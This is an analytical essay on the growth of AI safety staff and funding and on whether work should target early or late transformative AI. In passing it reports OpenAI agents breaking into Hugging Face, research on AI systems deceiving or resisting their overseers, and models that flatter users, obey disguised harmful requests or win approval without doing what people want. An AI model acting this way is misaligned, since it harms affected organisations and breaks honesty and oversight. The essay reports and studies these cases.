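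The number of training places is also growing quickly. MATS took 98 fellows in *Summer 2025* and has since moved from two cohorts a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). Three cohorts of about 120 fellows would provide 360 places a year, up from around 200. Kidd says that 80% of fellows from before 2025 now work on AI safety. If the same share of new fellows do so, MATS would produce nearly 290 researchers a year, about a quarter of the whole field in McAleese's 2025 count.

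Other programmes add many more people. The review of hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the field employed in 2025. Even if only a quarter of them found safety jobs, the field would grow by about half. That estimate is probably high, because some people do several fellowships, some already work in the field, and experienced staff to supervise them are scarce. Still, it makes 40% growth in 2026 more plausible than 21%.

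### Philanthropic funding

Funding has grown even faster than staff. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list of what the main funders gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects them to give in 2026, called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table uses the list as it stood on 1 November and includes the eight funders with figures above zero for both years.

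| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,436 |

The total rises about two and a half times in one year, and several newcomers would push it higher. The bulletin lists the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million in 2026, Astralis at $100 million and Lightcone Commons at $45 million. However, the OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final.

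Coefficient Giving makes up about 70% of the total in both years, so its figures matter most. The $409 million combines two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks generally. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts biosecurity separately and gives $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026. That would be about sixfold growth in two years. Replacing the $409 million in the table with $351 million would make the rise in the total 2.8 times rather than 2.5.

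These are commitments, though, and a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient's grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together, these two grants add about $138 million to total commitments but only about $58 million to a typical year's spending. The timing of commitments is also uneven. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

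The figures in the smaller rows are less certain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down, and a summer edition of the bulletin had expected $350 million. Macroscopic said it would give up to $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. Some money also appears twice, such as when a large funder gives a smaller one money to make grants, although Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

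The rows also overlap because the same few people fund several of them. SFF gave away $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and nearly all of that came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder and supplied $29 million. Without his money, SFF would have given about as much in 2026 as in each of the three years before. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also Coefficient's main donors.

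So most of the surge reflects the decisions of one couple and their staff. That makes it weak evidence of a trend, though the money is just as useful. Two more years of tripling would take Coefficient's AI safety giving to $9 billion a year, more than the total of about $7 billion that Smith reported it had given to all causes in its whole history. Philanthropy could grow that much only with new donors, most likely people who own shares in AI companies.

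Funding can also shrink. The Long-Term Future Fund, once a standard source of small grants, gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

Total effort has therefore grown much faster measured in dollars than in people. Headcount is probably the better guide for comparing worlds where AI comes early with worlds where it comes late. Coefficient says that its own work is limited mainly by staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to do them. It also encourages grantees to spend more on computing power and to pay higher salaries. More computing power allows more research, but doubling an existing researcher's salary doubles the spending without doubling the work.

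### Government spending

Government effort is easier to see in staff than in grants. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute. These 135 people made up about an eighth of the field in 2025, and none of their jobs existed in 2022. Assuming each person costs $250,000 a year, governments were spending about $34 million a year on these staff, much less than philanthropists gave.

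That leaves out computing power and research grants, which often combine public and private money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists are among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside researchers. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

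Government safety staff grew differently from the rest of the field, going from almost nothing to over a hundred people within about two years as governments set up three offices. It makes little sense to fit a growth rate to this increase, because a government can create a safety institute only once, and what happens afterwards depends on budgets that the next government may cut.

### Whether safety is keeping up with AI development

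The AI safety field can grow by 40% a year and still fall behind work on making AI more capable. McAleese's count puts the growth of technical safety staff at 21% a year. One reader compared this with a chart of researchers working on AI capabilities and estimated that their number grows by 30 to 40% a year. The leading companies have at times grown far faster. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Kidd estimates that frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year in recent years, though he doesn't say whether he means staff, revenue or something else.

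The AI safety workforce is much smaller than the AI development workforce. The 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found made up about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development from January 2010 to February 2026, an average of around 100,000 a year. The safety field of 2025 was about 1% of that yearly average, though postings don't match the number of people hired, since companies may advertise a job twice or never fill it.

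By contrast, safety's share of conference papers rose from 1% to over 8% in four years. But AI companies publish less of their work than universities do, so safety's share of all work inside the companies could have shrunk even as its share of papers grew.

If a problem becomes ten times harder, the chance of solving it falls. But under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher-year still depends only on total effort, as long as the outcome remains uncertain. So the larger safety field in a world where AI comes late still counts as more effort, even if development outpaces safety and the field faces a larger task.

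The comparison does matter if safety work goes out of date. Suppose each new generation of AI makes most earlier safety research useless. The late world could not then draw on its first fifteen years of effort, so its advantage in total effort would shrink. But today's work would be part of that outdated research, so it would be worth very little in the late world. This would strengthen the case for aiming present work at early AI, regardless of how many people join later.

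### Exponential growth, a jump or a plateau

The ratio of late to early effort depends most on how long growth continues, and the data provide little evidence about that. The table starts with McAleese's 1,100 people and projects the size of the field over 20 years under several assumptions. As in the earlier examples, it compares a world where transformative AI arrives in 20 years with one where it arrives in 5, and it assumes that the growth would happen without present work.

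| How the field grows | Effort over 20 years, relative to 5 years | Size in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year for 5 years, then flat | 5.2 | 2,400 |
| 21% a year for 10 years, then flat | 11 | 6,100 |
| 21% a year throughout | 28 | 41,000 |
| 40% a year for 5 years, then flat | 6.3 | 4,200 |
| 40% a year for 10 years, then flat | 25 | 23,000 |
| 40% a year throughout | 191 | 657,000 |
| 233 more people every year | 8.5 | 5,500 |

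If growth stops after five years, the ratio is 5 or 6 whether the field had been growing by 21% or 40%. If growth never stops, the same difference in rates changes the ratio from 28 to 191. The disagreement about McAleese's method therefore matters only to someone who expects growth to last a decade or more.

A sudden jump changes the ratio even less. If the field tripled tomorrow and then stayed the same size, the 20-year world would get four times the effort of the 5-year world, the same as if the field had never grown. If the tripling came after two years, the ratio would be about 5.

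These differences are large enough to change decisions. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 90% chance of arriving in 20 should prepare for early AI only if the ratio is above 9. That person should prepare for early AI if the field grows by 21% a year for a decade, and for late AI if it adds 233 people a year or levels off after five years.

The evidence fits several of these paths. McAleese found that an exponential curve described technical staff best. But grouping the staff in his table by their organisation's founding year gives 110 people at organisations founded in 2021, 122 for 2022, 136 for 2023, 83 for 2024 and 24 for 2025. It looks as if fewer new organisations are opening, but the drop may only reflect that he finished counting in September 2025, when the youngest organisations had barely started hiring. Safety's share of conference papers has risen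 by about two percentage points a year since 2024, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. Coefficient's giving looks exponential over three years, but a single jump would fit equally well.

The figure of 657,000 people is not a serious forecast. McAleese used rough figures from ChatGPT to compare AI safety with other large technical efforts. The Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers, and around 3,000 work on site at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He took this to suggest that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. Much larger efforts are possible, since the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, but it had a government budget and a national deadline. If AI safety turns out more like the Genome Project, it will level off at about 3,000 people, reaching that size within about six years at 21% growth or three at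 40%, and the ratio will be closer to 5 than to 28.

Another count in a few years would help somewhat. If the field keeps adding people at its average pace from 2022 to 2025, it will have about 1,800 in 2028. It will have about 1,950 if it grows 21% a year, and about 3,000 if it grows 40% a year. A careful count could show whether 40% growth had continued, but it could not distinguish 1,800 from 1,950, since McAleese's count may already be missing hundreds of people. Over 20 years, though, those two paths lead to very different ratios, 8.5 and 28.

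## Whether later money and people can replace earlier work

Measuring total effort in researcher-years treats a year of work in 2045 as a substitute for a year of work in 2026. This could mislead in either direction. If the field can't turn a large, late increase in money into useful work, or if some research takes many years however many people do it, 28 times the effort won't produce 28 times the progress. But research from 2026 may also be out of date by 2045, and would then do little for a late world even if hardly anyone else had worked on the problem.

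### How quickly money becomes work

Before money produces research, a grantmaker has to find a project, someone has to lead it, and experienced researchers have to supervise new ones. By one count from early 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and gave away more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator.

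The team had tripled its staff over the year, and its giving had grown 3.5-fold from $40 million. One member thought the money did about as much good per dollar as before. If so, good projects went unfunded in 2024 because nobody had time to look at them. But he was judging his own team's grants, and their results will take years to show.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same complaint about larger sums. It says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of that money is held up because there are so few people to advise them. Its author was recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient at the time, so the claim calls for some caution.

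Each grantmaker can give out less money when the projects don't exist yet. The head of Coefficient's AI governance team explains in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that finding a founder and persuading them to start a project takes much more staff time than assessing a renewal or an application.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a funder is short of staff. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had still not listed AI grants that Manifund puts at more than $130 million. The grants come from its AI resilience programme, which covers model safety as well as defences against biological and cyber attacks. The foundation had publicly named only three people on the programme, and it had no application route for AI safety work. But by late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved grant agreements worth over $750 million. Recipients may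 already have some of the unlisted money, so the failure to list the grants is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provides better evidence, because people inside the process have described it. SFF had planned to give $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round, with six people reviewing applications. Two smaller tracks brought the expected total to between $14 million and $28 million. The round closed in April, and at the end of September SFF recommended $63 million. Half of this came through one of the smaller tracks, which SFF had expected to give $2 million to $4 million.

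*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* had promised results in September, so the round as a whole was on time. But the head of the company that runs the process admitted to delays in grant decisions, and said that some applications recommended by the evaluators had gone no further. One of the 2026 recommenders, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the process slow and bad for everyone involved, and guessed that the grants had more than half the value a better system would have got from the same budget.

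The volume of money was only part of the problem, because the process had also provoked a backlash from some evaluators. SFF has since set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on grants that some people think would do harm. More staff would not settle disagreements about whether a grant is harmful. Delay also matters more if AI comes soon, since five months is 8% of the remaining time if AI is 5 years away but only 2% if it is 20 years away.

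Funders can speed up slow approval processes. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

People who can run such an institute are harder to produce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders launched in September 2026, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress and offers a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation over 18 to 36 months. After that, grants can exceed $200 million.

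Someone who took the full time over the first two stages would need 27 to 54 months. If they started at the end of 2026, they would be ready for the largest grants between early 2029 and mid-2031. By then, most of the time available would have passed if transformative AI arrives in five years. Coefficient lets successful founders apply for the next stage after only three months, so the best ones could move much faster. However, an organisation still has to hire, and Coefficient says the time this takes makes money received now worth more than money received in two years.

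Forethought claims that a rich safety community could not spend most of its money before the end of 2027. This looks right if the community has tens of billions of dollars, as Forethought has in mind. Coefficient expects to commit just over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If it tripled that in 2027, it would commit about $4 billion over the two years, which is a tenth of a $40 billion fortune but most of a $5 billion one.

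Some kinds of spending need few safety researchers. One proposal for the OpenAI Foundation's money would put billions into media and political campaigns, because people in those industries already know how to spend such sums. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, for example, spent $1.1 billion. But spending quickly on publicity may not attract much attention. A recent documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States.

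### What happened when governments spent faster

Economists have studied the same problem in government research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries, and that the number of scientists hardly changes in the short run when pay rises. Extra money therefore goes partly into higher pay for the same people. Using American wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers.

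*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a newspaper-style account of his findings, reports that electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers also gained, but civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research federal spending produces may be 30 to 50% too high. Researchers' pay also rose at companies that received no federal money, so those companies could afford less research.

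Similarly, when AI safety funders hire from one another, the hiring funder gains an experienced grantmaker but the total supply stays the same. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and in November Schmidt's website still named no successor. The foundation had also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, as Smith reports.

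The supply of AI safety workers may be less constrained than the supply of physicists in Goolsbee's study. The field had about 1,100 people in 2025, and far more engineers build AI systems. Higher salaries could attract a thousand of them without raising pay much across the industry. If some had been making AI more capable, safety would also benefit from their leaving that work. The shortage is worse for experienced supervisors and founders, because a machine-learning engineer with no safety background can't immediately replace one.

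#### The doubling of the NIH budget

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined one of the largest sudden increases in research funding, when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The increase was 76% after inflation, or 66% by an index of biomedical research costs.

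Much of the money went into larger grants. From 1997 to 2003 the average new award grew by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the number of new awards grew by 30%. During the doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers in biology rose by 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had trained outside the United States.

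Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the money raised scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of American papers did not rise even though their share of the research budget did. Another study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one, and found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published.

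None of this proves the money was wasted. Publications might have slowed without it, or the papers might have become better. Freeman and Van Reenen couldn't rule this out, and most biomedical scientists believed the doubling had sped up discovery. The two economists thought the same increase would probably have achieved more if Congress had spread it over a longer period.

Their explanation is that the cost of expanding rises faster than the speed of expansion. Setting up one laboratory disrupts existing work, and setting up five at once is more than five times as disruptive. A common assumption is that each year's cost is proportional to the square of that year's increase. If a field adds X researchers over n years, it adds X/n a year, and the total cost is proportional to n × (X/n)², or X²/n. Completing the same expansion in 5 years instead of 20 then costs four times as much.

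The end of a funding surge also causes problems. NIH funding grew by only 3% in 2004 and had stopped growing by 2006. Researchers who had trained during the boom then competed for fewer grants, and the success rate for new applications fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. Scientists responded by applying more often, so successful applicants were submitting about two proposals per grant. This left them less time for research and for reviewing others' proposals.

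Freeman and Van Reenen describe the number of researchers as a stock. Each year's total is the previous year's, minus the people who leave, plus the newcomers. Suppose AI safety has 1,100 people and a tenth of the field leaves every year. To double to 2,200 in two years, the field would need about 690 newcomers a year, and then only 220 a year to stay at that size. Doubling over ten years would take about 280 a year, and then 220. Training programmes built for the two-year route would therefore end up about three times as large as the field needs.

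If AI arrives in five years, there may be no time for this slump. The field therefore has to fund a rapid expansion if AI comes early, but is more likely to suffer the consequences of expanding too fast if AI comes late.

### Research that can't be hurried

More money and people also can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs serial time. A hundred people can test a hundred AI models for the same flaw in a month. But if a theory takes ten steps, and researchers need a year to absorb each step before they can see the next, a hundred people will still need about ten years.

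If AI comes late, starting a long project now makes a difference only if a later start would not finish in time. Suppose a project takes eight years and someone else would start it three years from now anyway. Starting today makes a difference only if AI arrives between 8 and 11 years from now. If AI arrives in 5 years, neither attempt will be finished, and if it arrives in 20, both will. Starting today would matter in the 20-year case only if the project took more than 17 years, or if the other person waited more than 12 years to start.

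If every completed step is useful, a head start is worth more when AI comes soon. A two-year head start gives five years of progress instead of three if AI arrives in five years, and twenty years instead of eighteen if it arrives in twenty. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of steps completed, the head start is worth nearly five times as much in the five-year case.

Nobody knows how much AI safety research has this structure. Ord thought it clearly wrong to save all research until the last possible year, but he didn't know how far ahead serial work has to begin, or how the benefit of starting early compares with the risk of choosing the wrong problem. This risk is greatest for long projects, since a team that spends eight years on the wrong problem may have no time left for the right one.

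Some work has an obvious minimum duration. For example, a study of how an AI system's behaviour changes over three years of use needs at least three years. For theoretical research, the minimum is a guess, because a good idea can sometimes make five planned steps unnecessary.

#### Duplicated effort

Even work that people can do in parallel becomes less efficient as more of them do it, partly because they duplicate each other's work. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. The list shows that even the best scientists duplicate each other's work, but we can't use it to measure how much effort this wastes, because it leaves out the many discoveries that only one person made and the many failures that several people repeated. Some duplication is also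 useful, since a second team's result can be a check on the first.

Coordination also takes time. Ord cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. Ten people who all need to talk to each other form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. Research groups avoid most of this communication by dividing into small teams, but each team then knows less about what the others are doing.

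In their spending model, Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year. Nobody has measured the true figure for AI safety. The NIH results fit this kind of assumption, since a much larger budget didn't visibly raise publication growth, but they can't confirm a particular number.

### Redwood, METR and the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. METR began in 2022 as a small evaluation team inside another nonprofit. Redwood had been studying how AI systems might deceive or resist the people running them, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped carry out the investigation.

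OpenAI needed help within weeks. A donor who first became worried on the day of the attack could not have assembled a team like this that quickly at any price. Even Project Tailwind's smallest grants allow 9 to 18 months to test an idea and build a team. This is the clearest case in AI safety where later funding could not have replaced early funding.

Coefficient's early grants, which helped Redwood get started, made the difference to whether it existed in July 2026. The $36 million grant that made the news came only eight months before the attack, when Redwood was already about four years old. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues more generally that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made small ones first. This argument comes from a fund that makes small grants, but the Redwood case supports it.

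Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith that groups like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is probably right, but the value of the early funding depends on how much better Redwood's analysis was than the one OpenAI would have obtained without Redwood. OpenAI might have hired a security company or asked a government institute. Nobody knows how large the difference was, or yet knows whether the investigation made another attack less likely.

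Hindsight is also a problem. Berger said that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety had aged well, and Redwood is an obvious example because OpenAI called on it. A fair test of early funding would include the groups that received money in the same years but that nobody called on in July, as well as the groups that closed.

The case doesn't clearly favour either timeline. The attack happened in 2026, and having experienced investigators was useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2031 or 2046. There may still be only a few similar groups by 2031, but there could be dozens by 2046, when one more or fewer would hardly matter. If the case shows that experienced groups are scarce and slow to build, it supports early grants to prepare for AI that arrives soon at least as much as it supports building groups for AI that arrives later.

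If AI comes late, Redwood could matter more through its people. Berger thinks regulators could later hire staff from groups like Redwood. If governments begin to regulate AI seriously in the 2030s, they will need people who have already spent years examining it, and a sudden increase in an agency's budget will not create them.

### Early research that goes out of date

Other early work may be worthless by the time anyone needs it. Ord estimates that research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. Several smaller risks can multiply to cause a loss that large, even if none of them is severe.

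Suppose a project has a 60% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking the right approach, and a 50% chance of being work that nobody else would have done. Suppose also that the work is only 60% as productive without later tools. Multiplying these invented figures gives 9%.

There have been examples on both sides since 2014. When Ord was writing, MIRI was mainly studying the mathematics of idealised reasoning systems. AI companies later built language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and MIRI's mathematics plays little part in how they make those models safer. On the other hand, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. They first tested this on simulated robots and video games, and companies later used the same method to turn language models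 into chatbots.

Only three years separate the two projects. The later one used neural networks, which were already improving quickly, so its researchers did not have to foresee as much. But some of its success illustrates another of Ord's worries. Training on human judgements made AI products much more useful, so companies might soon have developed the method without any concern for safety. Researchers also disagree about whether it has made advanced AI less dangerous, since a system can learn to win approval without doing what people want.

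These are two memorable cases, and forgotten research is harder to recall. They make a high failure rate plausible, but we can't infer from them whether the average project from 2014 kept a tenth of its value or a third.

Researchers often stay in the field longer than their results stay useful. Redwood's first large project tried to stop a language model from describing injuries in stories, a very different problem from the investigation it carried out in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who in 2018 proposed that AI systems could debate each other to help humans judge their answers, now leads Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

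Freeman and Van Reenen give an economic reason to count this separately. A research project produces findings anyone can use and also makes the researcher more skilled. They argue that funders should therefore prefer a young scientist to an equally good one near retirement, because the young one will use the skill for longer. The same reasoning applies to AI timelines. Someone who learns to do safety research in 2026 can use the skill for about 5 years if AI arrives in 2031, and for about 20 if it arrives in 2046, even if the project they learned on is useless by then.

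### Recalculating the ratio of late to early effort

The earlier calculations gave a 20-year world 28 times the effort of a 5-year world if staff numbers grow by 21% a year. That assumes that twice as many people do twice as much useful research. If they do less than that, staff who join later add less research per person, and the ratio is lower. The table shows how the ratio changes when doubling a year's staff less than doubles that year's research. It assumes that the field's growth doesn't depend on present work.

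| Extra research from doubling a year's staff | Research in the 20-year world relative to the 5-year world | Chance of early AI needed to favour early-aimed work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 3% |
| 68% | 16 | 6% |
| 41% | 9.4 | 10% |
| 23% | 6.5 | 13% |
| 0% | 4 | 20% |

The bottom row describes work that depends only on the number of years, such as a long series of steps that extra people can't speed up. The row above it uses Cook and Corlouer's guess. Someone who gives the 5-year world a 10% chance would prioritize early AI if extra people were fully productive, but late AI if that guess is right.

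Limits on spending can also push the ratio the other way. Suppose donors have $40 billion ready today, and the field can usefully spend $1 billion in the first year and 50% more in each year after that. In the 5-year world, it spends about $13 billion, and the other $27 billion is unspent when AI arrives. In the 20-year world, it has spent everything by the eighth year. The same money pays for three times as much work in the 20-year world, which makes the 5-year world relatively more neglected. A donor then can't do much for the 5-year world by adding money, but a researcher or founder who helps the field spend what it has could do a great deal.

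If research goes out of date, present research loses value in the late world. Ord was thinking of a period of 25 to 35 years, and a loss of nine-tenths over that time is about 6 to 9% a year. At 7% a year, work done now keeps a third as much of its value in the 20-year world as in the 5-year one. Other people's research goes out of date too, but this makes up for only a little of the loss, because it lowers the late world's usable total from 28 times the early world's to about 24 times. An extra unit of present research is then worth about 70 times as much in the early world as in the late one, the same as if the field grew by 30% a year and nothing went out of date.

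The figure of 70 is probably too high, because one of Ord's reasons for discounting early research was that others might do it anyway, and the comparison of total effort already allows for that. The figure also assumes that extra people are fully productive. If we combine the 7% annual loss with Cook and Corlouer's 23%, the ratio falls to about 14, half its starting value.

The answer can be different for work that brings people into the field. If a shortage of experienced supervisors limits growth, adding one now increases the number of people who can join later. Suppose a new recruit spends three years learning, and from the fourth year on trains one newcomer a year, who stays in the field and starts full work the year after. Counting the recruit's learning years, the recruit and the newcomers will together do 6 researcher-years of work if AI arrives in 5 years and 156 if it arrives in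 20, which is 26 times as much. This almost cancels the 28-fold difference in total effort, so hiring the recruit is worth about the same in both cases.

The example assumes that supervisors stay scarce for two decades. If they are scarce only for the next ten years, the people trained after that would have joined anyway, and the recruit adds 111 researcher-years in the late world instead of 156. Hiring that person is then worth about one and a half times as much in the early world as in the late one. The example also assumes that the recruit stays for 20 years, which is a lot to expect when few people have worked in the field that long.

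## AI systems as the largest future source of safety work

AI systems might make the shortage of trained people matter much less. Forethought argues that spending on AI workers could scale far better than spending on people. Once an AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can buy computing power for, without having to search for them. If AI systems come to do most safety research, the size of the human field will be a poor guide to total effort.

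### How AI labour changes the ratio

Suppose people do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work if transformative AI arrives in 5 years and 280,000 if it arrives in 20, a 28-fold gap. If AI systems also do the equivalent of 1,000,000 researcher-years before the deadline in both cases, the totals become 1,010,000 and 1,280,000, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

But if takeoff is fast in the early world, AI systems may have time for only 50,000 researcher-years of work. The early total is then 60,000, and the ratio is about 21.

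| AI labour in the 5-year world | AI labour in the 20-year world | Late effort relative to early effort | Chance of early AI needed to favour early-aimed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 44% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 5.5 | 15% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 21 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 2% |

As the last row shows, AI labour can even widen the gap. This happens whenever the late world gets more than 28 times as much AI labour as the early one.

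The ratio falls to 1.3 because AI labour reduces the value of early work more than that of late work. Under logarithmic returns, a million researcher-years of AI labour cut the value of an extra human researcher-year about a hundredfold in the early world and nearly fivefold in the late one.

Someone who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be should average the value of extra work over the possibilities, as with uncertain growth. Suppose that if AI comes early, safety work is equally likely to get 50,000 researcher-years of AI labour (in a fast takeoff) or 1,000,000 (in a slow one), and that if AI comes late, it gets 1,000,000. Extra work is then worth about 11 times as much in the early scenario as in the late one, so an even chance of a fast takeoff preserves much of the case for focusing on early scenarios.

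### Whether AI that comes soon also takes off fast

AI can contribute only after it becomes good enough to do useful safety research and before the outcome is settled. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI agent can run around the clock. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, 46,000 agents would do about 50,000 researcher-years of work in three months and about 1,000,000 in five years.

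Companies already run agents on this scale. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in August 2026 Anthropic had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. But an hour of their work is not generally worth an hour of a good researcher's, and most of it was probably not about safety.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI comes late. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely on it more. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

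The link could fail if AI comes late because researchers lack one important idea, while companies keep building data centres. When someone finds the idea, there may be enough computing power to run millions of copies of the AI at once, and takeoff could be very fast. There would then be plenty of AI workers but little time to use them for safety work.

AI could also start helping early without a fast takeoff. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz quotes a warning in Anthropic's November 2026 share-sale filing that the company "may imminently" meet its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence. But if the acceleration did begin in 2026 and transformative AI arrived in 2031, even the 5-year world would have several years of AI labour beforehand.

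### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

In the spring, Anthropic published an experiment on training a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do with proper supervision.

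Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. After five more days the agents had closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work, according to Anthropic. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked about 112. The models they trained were also very small by current standards.

#### Ten failures with existing tests

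*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea on a wider range of problems. It covered ten kinds of AI misbehavior, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. All ten already had public tests.

For each failure, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 first reviewed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, submitted its code to an AI monitor, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see each other's results. Each failure also had a hidden test, which the agents could not use to improve their methods.

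For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass that idea.

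Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably benefited from luck. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training itself, and the researchers were paid $150.

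The team also tried the method on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a safety audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the scores don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

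Anthropic announced the work in August 2026 under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The paper's current title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

#### Two questions without a score

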